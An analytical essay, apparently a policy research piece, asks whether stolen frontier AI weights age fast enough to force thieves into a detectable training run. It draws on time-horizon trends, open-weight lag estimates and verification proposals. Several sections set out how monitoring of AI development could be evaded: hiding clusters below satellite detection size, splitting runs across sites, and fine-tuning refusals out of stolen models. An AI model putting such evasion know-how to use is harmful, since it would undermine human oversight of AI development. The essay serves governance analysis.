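# Does the rapid ageing of stolen AI model weights make training-run monitoring effective again?

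## How weight theft gets round training-run monitoring, and why ageing might close the gap

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that applies them to whatever a user types in. Developers produce the weights through training, and few organisations can pay for the largest training runs. Many proposals for governing AI therefore focus on training, on the assumption that if inspectors know who is running the largest computations, they know who is building the most capable models. Training-run monitoring means any system of reports, inspections, chip counts or intelligence that might reveal a large run.

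Someone who steals a model's finished weights gets its capabilities without doing the training run that inspectors monitor. One reply is that a stolen model becomes outdated within months as the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) advances, so a thief who wants to keep up must then train a successor where monitors can see it.

### Training, inference and copying

During training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and analysts measure the total computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers then usually add further training, called post-training, to teach the model particular skills or habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. During inference, when somebody uses the trained model, the weights stay fixed and the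 chips only run the user's text through them.

Training a model takes far more computation than producing one answer with it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model with a trillion weights therefore uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to produce a thousand-token answer. A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 500 billion times as much.

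A run of that size is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a standard 2023 AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the computation takes roughly 80,000 chip-years, or about 320,000 chips working for three months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they draw about 450 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station. Newer chips would lower these figures, but very few companies make them. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base their scheme on chips. Inspectors would locate and track the chips, and check that no data centre has enough unexplained chip-hours for a run above an agreed compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite existing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), but they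 describe the size of a run as only sometimes a proxy for risk.

Copying a model's weights involves no training run for monitors to detect. *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the weights as stored in "what amounts to a single computer file" and calls access to them "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours. The original file stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

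Suppose a treaty requires every state to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A company in one country trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and reports the run, which inspectors record in a register. Another country's intelligence service then copies the weights. That country now has a 10^27 FLOP model but has done no training that it had to report. The register is still an accurate record of training runs, but it doesn't show everyone who has the model. Stealing the model is also much cheaper than training it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats theft by a foreign state as one of three emergencies the US government should plan for. It quotes an account from RAND, the American research institute, in which the thief gets the model for "a tiny fraction of the cost" of making it.

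Monitors could look for the many chips a thief needs to run the model for many users, but running a model is permitted under any rule that counts only training. One of the devices that Scher and Thiergart find most promising has the same gap. It restricts the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, say 128 at a time, so that the groups cannot work together on a large training run but can still run text inference efficiently. A state with stolen weights could accept that restriction and lose very little. Scher and Thiergart also discuss monitoring inference directly, but they consider it difficult because monitors would have to know about all of it. Their best suggestion is to stop the weights from leaving the data centre and then watch the data centre closely, which is too late once the weights have been stolen.

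### Limiting capability and limiting who has it

How much weight theft undermines monitoring depends on what the monitoring is for, and discussions tend to conflate two aims. Some people want to limit how capable any model becomes, because they think models beyond a certain level would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Others want to limit who holds capable models, and would accept a trusted company or government continuing to build them.

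Stealing the weights of the world's best model creates a second copy but doesn't make the model any more capable. The theft therefore has no immediate effect on a limit on how capable models may be, though a limit on who may hold such a model has failed outright.

Scher and Thiergart's work includes both aims. On training, they mainly want to verify that nobody exceeds an agreed amount of compute, which limits capability. They also say that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights. The US government could then govern frontier AI through domestic regulation. This second arrangement limits who holds the models, and it lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights.

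*Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator approve models before training begins, partly to protect against theft, because a thief can take a model that its developer has trained but not yet released. If the regulator refuses approval before training, there is no model to steal.

Whether ageing helps depends on the purpose of monitoring, because a stolen model falls behind newer models as it ages but keeps its abilities. Ageing helps if the purpose is to keep a rival away from the frontier, but it is much less clear that it helps if the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of the rival's hands. A limit on capability adds another difficulty, because if it worked, it would slow the frontier and the stolen model would stay current for longer.

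### The public record of weight theft

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, found none as of December 2025. Nothing in the news through November 2026 appears to change that, though a few incidents came close enough to weight theft to be worth distinguishing from it.

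The closest case involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers but does not develop frontier models itself. On 9 November 2026, Fireworks said that an intrusion in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese-language summary of the company's notice, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), reports that the intruders had access to the unfinished weights of a few customers' models. Someone therefore probably did gain access to model weights in 2026, but there is no sign that any of them belonged to a frontier model.

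The intruders may not have been after the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the early October attack on Fireworks. Another intrusion followed on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of what Google's investigators call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. In some of those cases, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. For a criminal who wants money, hijacked access has an advantage over stolen weights because the victim pays for the chips.

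Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, had a security breach in July 2026. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it had no evidence of tampering with the public models. The weights of those models are not worth stealing, because anyone can download them for free.

The largest public accusation of the year concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Distillation differs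 from weight theft because the stronger model's weights never leave their owner, and whoever distils still has to do some training.

The fairly clean public record is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model, because we would expect such a record either way. A state that had stolen one would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know, or might know and not say. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that its author calls hastily written, points out that a thief who offered the model to the public would be easy to identify. For instance, the developer could have trained the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, and could then test the public model with that passphrase. A thief who used the model only in private would not run this risk.

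People who work on AI security treat weight theft as a current threat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for guarding weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories, as they disclose. The paper raises the same concern about theft as the treaty example, that a rival with the weights can reproduce a model's capabilities without doing the research behind them.

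### The ageing argument

A defender of monitoring can answer that the thief has got hold of something perishable. Nobody seems to have published this answer as a single argument, although several writers hold parts of it. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. The theft happens once.
2. The frontier moves on within months.
3. An outdated model is worth little.
4. Catching up again takes a large training run.
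5. Monitors would see that run.

If all five are true, theft only delays the effect of monitoring. The thief has a frontier model until it ages, and must then either fall behind the frontier or start a training run that inspectors will find.

Suppose a model stays valuable for L months after its developer finishes it, and a thief copies it when it is *a* months old. The register then omits an important holder for L − *a* months. If the model stays valuable for twelve months and the thief copies it at four, the omission lasts eight months. Faster progress at the frontier shortens L. A thief who could also steal the next model would restart this period, so the argument has to assume a single theft.

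The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. They are not independent, because premise 3 depends heavily on premise 2, so the figure only illustrates that an argument can be doubtful even when each of its premises is plausible.

Banerjee gives the best support for premise 3, that an outdated model is worth little. Banerjee supposes that a state racing to build advanced AI might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth much. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer is paying for something that will soon be free. The thief also couldn't earn the money back by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could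 release its own best model in response.

This argument is about what the stolen model adds to the free alternatives, so it does not show that the model is harmless.

Banerjee also gives some support to premise 4, that catching up takes a large run. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little about the methods that produced it, so they are a poor guide to building the next one. But Banerjee adds that anyone who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's trade secrets too, and a thief with those secrets could train a successor more cheaply. A thief could also recover some of the lost ground without repeating the initial run. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power as they produce an answer, although larger initial runs still help. Both techniques work on an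 existing model, so a thief could apply them to the stolen one.

Premise 1, the single theft, has only tentative support. Banerjee suggests that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", but would not be surprised if there were many. On premise 5, Scher and Thiergart believe that verification is probably feasible given enough political will, but say that most of their mechanisms need years of development first. They also expect anyone breaking an agreement to spread the forbidden run over many small sites. Few people would dispute premise 2 in outline, though there is disagreement over the number of months.

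### Why one stolen model might be enough

The main counterargument accepts that models age and denies that this rescues monitoring. It has two parts, one about misuse and one about research.

The part about misuse is an objection to premise 3. A stolen model can still do a year later whatever it could do on the day of the theft. If that is enough for some decisive act of misuse, better models released in the meantime make no difference. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development, by a thief who has first trained the model further to remove its refusals. The bioterrorism example is plausible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards that run on the developer's own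 servers, such as filters and account bans, do not apply to a stolen copy.

A defender of the ageing argument can reply that if open-weight models reach the same level a few months later, the theft has only brought the danger forward by those few months. That may well be right, but it is an awkward reply for a supporter of monitoring. If anyone with an internet connection can download the dangerous ability shortly afterwards, monitoring large runs would not have kept it from determined people for long, even without the theft. The more natural conclusion is that premise 3 is reasonable for competition between states or companies, where rank matters, but doubtful for any ability that is dangerous in itself.

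The research part bears mainly on premise 4. The thief uses the stolen model for AI research, and the гain depends on its research multiplier, the number of times faster that research goes with the model than without it. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using a future model, GPT-8, internally, that it makes research five times faster, and that a lagging country steals it. In six months, the country's researchers could do work that would have taken them thirty months without the model. Some of that work could improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. The successor would then need a smaller training run than anyone expected, possibly one below the threshold, which would cast doubt on premise 5 as well as premise 4.

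The speedup is easy to overrate because the multiplier compares the thief's research speed only with its own earlier speed. The company is still using the stolen model or a better one, probably with more chips. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which one generation of AI speeds up a company's research two- or threefold and the next generation tenfold. They invented the figures for a planning exercise, but the scenario shows how ageing could still put the thief at a disadvantage. A thief with the older model would work much faster than before but still lose ground to the company. The research argument therefore casts more doubt on the claim that catching up takes a large, visible effort than on the claim that the thief falls behind.

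The motive for theft is also strongest for models that the developer is still building or using only internally. Banerjee sees real value in stealing such a model if it speeds up research, but suspects that theft may be less worth the trouble otherwise. These models have also aged least when the thief takes them.

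## How fast a frontier model falls behind

Premise 2 of the ageing argument is that the frontier moves on within months, but a stolen model can fall behind in several ways. A thief may care how far it trails the best model, how far it leads the best free download, how much it saves over training an equivalent model, or what it can do. The model ages at a different speed on each of the first three measures, while its capabilities stay the same.

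### Distance from the frontier

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. METR gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates the length of each. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

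If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, t months after the theft it is 2^(t/D) times the horizon of a model that was at the frontier when stolen. With D at 3.6, the factor is about 3.2 after six months and 10 after twelve. If the trend continued, a thief who took a 27-hour model today would face competitors with 86-hour models in six months and 270-hour models in a year. In working time, these three horizons are about three days, two weeks and almost seven weeks.

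How fast a frontier model falls behind depends a good deal on the doubling time, and estimates differ with the period and the tasks. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives several doubling times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also estimates time horizons, but on a separate set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8.

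| Estimate | Doubling time | Frontier's multiple after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, trend since 2023 | 4.8 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 | 17 |

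Premise 2 holds whichever of these rows is right. After a year, the stolen model's horizon is between a quarter and a seventeenth of the frontier's, and the most recent estimate is a tenth.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer who reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The ageing argument relies on ratios between horizons, and an error that multiplies every model's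 horizon by the same factor cancels out of those ratios. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean a tenfold better model, and it may not mean the same improvement each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which may make trends that start in 2023 or 2024 look steeper than they should. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to the one METR assumed, so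 the problem is smaller for a model someone might steal today.

A more basic worry is that the benchmark tasks don't resemble real work closely enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how models perform on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would again cancel out. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend on METR's chart. If that continues, a stolen model will age more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks.

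How fast a stolen model falls behind also depends on what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models against those checks. A model stolen for writing propaganda or analysing intercepted messages might fall behind more slowly than the 3.6-month figure suggests. There is less reason to expect this of a model stolen for software or AI research.

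### Distance from what anyone can download

Many thieves can accept being behind the frontier as long as they are ahead of everyone who relies on free models. Banerjee's doubts about the value of stolen weights were about this lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has twice measured how long it lasts, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index fits results from many benchmarks to a single scale, so it can compare models that have not taken all the same tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150.

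In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model had lagged behind the best closed model by an average of 3.5 months (given as 3 in Epoch's headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over time. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

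Epoch AI used a different method for its second estimate, in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, which is a generous definition of catching up. The average lag was four months by this definition, and six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

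The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights in April 2026. It scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was still more than six months behind at the end of May, but its margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wide enough to count it as level with closed models released after Gemini 3 Pro. The six-month figure is probably the better guide for a thief deciding whether stolen weights are still worth having, because a free model that might not be as good is not a full substitute.

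Open-weight models have lagged a little more in cyber skills. Using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

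The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a range for the lag because its two kinds of cyber test give different results. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. It also tested models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. One of these is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the separate tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

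AISI's "4 to 7 months" is therefore the spread between two kinds of test, not a statistical margin of error. AISI puts less weight on the 7-month figure because it has fewer ranges than tasks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. That figure still matters to a thief who wants an autonomous attacker, since the long attack is closer to the intended use. The equivalent estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the lag had shortened, but it seems to have stopped shortening since. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found an open-weight model from the autumn comparable to a closed one from June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

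All these estimates of the lag may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. The most likely reason, which Epoch AI calls plausible, is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. A developer can tune a model for a known test, or accidentally train it on answers that have spread across the web, and either raises the score more than the underlying ability. Private benchmarks remove this advantage, so the open model matches an older closed model than public scores suggest, perhaps by several months.

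Part of it may be an artefact of the testing, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. AISI also used third-party servers for the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

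The lag in months has stayed fairly steady while the frontier has sped up. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or roughly one point a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or more than two points a month since April. This comparison is rough because Epoch revises old scores as new results come in, but it agrees with evidence from inside Anthropic. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning,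 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the frontier is moving twice as fast and the open-weight lag stays at four to seven months, then open-weight developers have sped up as well, perhaps partly through distillation. Each month of exclusive possession now gives a thief a bigger capability lead than it did a year ago, so a lead of only a few months is weaker evidence that the weights aren't worth stealing.

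One case is close to a natural experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish without help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber abilities. The article comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the timing is close to Barry's six to seven months. Anyone who had copied Mythos Preview in April would have had about five months before a comparable model was free to download.

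### The cost of training an equal model

A stolen model also saves its thief the cost of training one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, treats this saving as the whole value of the theft and argues that it shrinks quickly. He supposes that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while developers get further improvements by spending a hundred times more on inference. Stealing the weights is then worth what it would cost to train a model of GPT-4's size. Ord uses a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that this cost falls about fourfold a year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient.

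If the cost of training an equal model falls fourfold a year, it halves every six months. A model that originally cost $1 billion to train could be matched for $500 million after six months, $250 million after a year and about $63 million after two. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more recent estimate that is nearly the same. It puts algorithmic progress at roughly threefold a year and hardware progress at 1.4-fold, which together cut the cost 4.2-fold a year and halve it in just under six months. This is one commentator's figure, and a proper measurement from 2026 would be useful.

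Only the algorithmic part of that decline reduces the number of operations, which compute thresholds are based on. If that number falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train requires about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year later and less than 10^26 after 25 months. The thief's costs therefore fall faster than the operation count that would make the run visible to monitors.

Followers may do far better than these averages. The data behind Epoch AI's May estimate put training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2. If these figures are right, Moonshot got nearly the same result with an eleventh of the compute. At a rate of threefold a year, it would have needed more than half. I would not rely on a single pair of models, especially since Epoch labels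 the GPT-5 figure speculative and tuning to public benchmarks could have inflated Kimi's score.

Ord's supposition about a plateau has not held everywhere. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so GPT-5 used roughly three times as much. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, about 24 times as much as GPT-4. That estimate is speculative too, and Epoch gives no figures for the leading closed models of spring 2026. The supply of chips has not levelled off either. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

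Even without the plateau, weights that a thief already has lose half their replacement value every six months, however large the next run is. But the value of a new theft depends on how large runs become. Ord notes that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If runs grew at that pace again while each operation became 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost of training the newest model would rise about 3.6-fold a year, and each year's theft would save more than the last.

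Ord also argues that the thief still has to pay for inference. At anything like the scale on which companies use leading models, this would cost far more than the training run that the thief avoided. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, similarly but more cautiously concludes that if the gains come at inference, securing weights becomes "somewhat" less valuable and access to chips matters more. This applies to computing power that developers use to answer users. If they use it for post-training instead, the results end up in the weights, and the thief gets them for free.

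In reply to a later argument of Ord's about inference costs, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Some of that fall comes from better chips and software, which would also make a stolen model cheaper to run, but some comes from newer, more efficient models, which wouldn't help the thief. AISI compared tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GLM-5.2 both solved every time. At list prices, they cost $15.17 each with Claude and $6.12 with GLM. List prices include a profit margin that a thief wouldn't pay, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, a stolen model can become more expensive to run than an equally capable model that is free to download.

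Dollar cost is also a poor measure of what a stolen model is worth to some thieves. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A government that can't buy enough chips at any price saves months of scarce chip time by stealing a finished model, and may value that time well above the dollar cost of the training run.

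### What the model can still do

A stolen model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft, and a thief can get more out of the same weights by spending more on inference. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. To make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute, the thief would need about 27 times as much inference per answer (10 to the power 1/0.7). The thief could afford that for a few important tasks but not for serving millions of users. Ord adds that many techniques for using more inference stop helping beyond some point, and that raising the limit takes research.

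What an old model can achieve with the same abilities can still change, because defenders may patch their software or acquire better models. Its dangers may therefore last without staying constant, but they do not shrink at the rate implied by METR's doubling time or the open-weight lag.

### Unreleased models and thieves with models of their own

The open-weight lags are all measured from the day a closed model is released to the public, so a thief who takes a model before then has extra time. Suppose a model is *u* months ahead of the public frontier when its developer finishes it, and open-weight models trail the public frontier by *g* months. Nobody can download an equally capable model until *u* + *g* months after the first one was finished. That sum is one way to estimate L, the number of months a model stays valuable. A thief who copies the model at age *a* then has *u* + *g* − *a*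 valuable months left.

Outsiders rarely learn how large *u* is. One exception is o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and opened to developers on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The released version differed slightly from the announced one, so the example is only a rough guide. Adding four months to an open-weight lag of four to seven months gives a useful life of eight to eleven months, about twice that of a model stolen on its release date. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models took until the long end of that range or beyond it to match o3's score. A Qwen model came within about a point and a half in July 2025, seven months after the announcement, and Kimi K2.5 scored higher in January 2026, after thirteen months.

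This strengthens the point that the best models to steal are those a developer is still using only internally, and it means that published lags understate how long a thief with access to such models stays ahead. Epoch AI likewise notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap between open and closed models is probably wider than the measured one.

A state with a strong laboratory of its own should compare the stolen model with the best one it already has, rather than with free models, because its own is at least as good as anything it could download. Its lead over free models can be small. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November, so by AISI's comparison with Claude Mythos 5, Moonshot was about four months behind the June frontier and people relying on downloaded models were about five. If Moonshot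 had the model internally for some months before October, its lag was shorter still. Such a state therefore gains *u* months plus its own laboratory's lag from the theft, and every improvement at home reduces the gain.

A state without a serious laboratory gets the full *u* + *g* months, but it is also less likely to have the chips and engineers to make much use of that time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That gap gives some idea of what stolen weights could offer a state with or without a serious laboratory.

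Premise 2 therefore holds on three of the four measures, and a frontier model falls behind on them within a few months to about a year. Whether premise 3 holds, that an outdated model is worth little, depends on which measure the thief cares about.

| Measure of age | How it changes after the theft | What it implies for premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | The frontier's time horizon is about 3.2 times the stolen model's after 6 months and 10 times after 12 | Supports it for a thief who needs to match the leaders, most clearly in software and mathematics |
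| Lead over free models | Gone about 4 to 7 months after public release, or 8 to 11 months after completion for a model with a 4-month unreleased lead; longer if private benchmarks are the better guide | Supports it once the lead has gone, because a download would do as well; the model may still be dangerous |
| Training cost avoided | Halves about every 6 months | Supports it only slowly: a quarter of the saving remains after a year, which is a lot if the run was large or chips are scarce |
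| Absolute ability | Does not fall, and can rise with more inference | Contradicts it wherever a fixed level of ability is enough for the thief's purpose |

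## Whether monitors would see the successor being trained

Premise 5 is that monitors would see the thief train a successor. If the thief needs a large run, of 10^27 FLOP or about 80,000 chip-years on H100s, monitors would have to establish that the thief controls enough chips and is using them to train a model. They can learn a good deal about the chips from outside the country, but very little about how the chips are being used unless the thief lets them in.

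### Signs that a large cluster exists

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten detection methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use five on its own: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more require the suspect state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The remaining two, automatic tracking of a chip's location and automatic reports of forbidden use, require chip makers to build in those functions. The list comes from a literature review and informal interviews, so it doesn't show how often the methods would work.

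Chip purchases are probably the easiest sign to trace, because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one firm makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre if they agreed to.

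Chips that suppliers have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and another 1.12 million only to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a harder search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably far lower, since the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

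Monitors can spot large sites by their buildings, heat and power use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must shed nearly all of it as heat, which takes cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They note that their 10-megawatt threshold comes from this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Below that size, a data centre's cooling looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

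Electricity use is a useful check on the images. Monitors who can measure the power reaching a site can estimate how many operations its chips perform, although Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. High power use also doesn't prove that a site is training an AI model. A 2023 estimate found that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and many of them do ordinary computing.

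At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to train a successor with 10^27 FLOP, and it would be long out of date by then. A cluster of 100,000 would take nine and a half months. The sites that satellites tend to miss are therefore too small, for now, for a run of this size, which is the best evidence for premise 5.

The case that monitors would detect the training is weaker if the thief is actively hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can then rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The upper end matters here because a cluster of that size could finish training the successor within a year.

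Even if satellites miss a large project, any of the engineers, builders or suppliers it employs might talk. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. How reliably people would expose a project depends on how many know about it and how loyal they are, and outsiders can't measure either.

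### Telling a training run from other work

A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but a data centre used to train a model looks much like one used to serve customers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that methods that don't need a state's consent reveal the broad shape of its activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but that detailed knowledge of its computations is "not reliably available to other states".

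This is a serious problem for premise 5, because the most worrying thief is a state with its own AI industry, which doesn't need to hide a cluster. If the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes only to China are, on average, as fast as H100s, about 7% of them could complete 10^27 FLOP in a year. Foreign monitors might know where every data centre involved is and still not know that one of them was training a successor to the stolen model.

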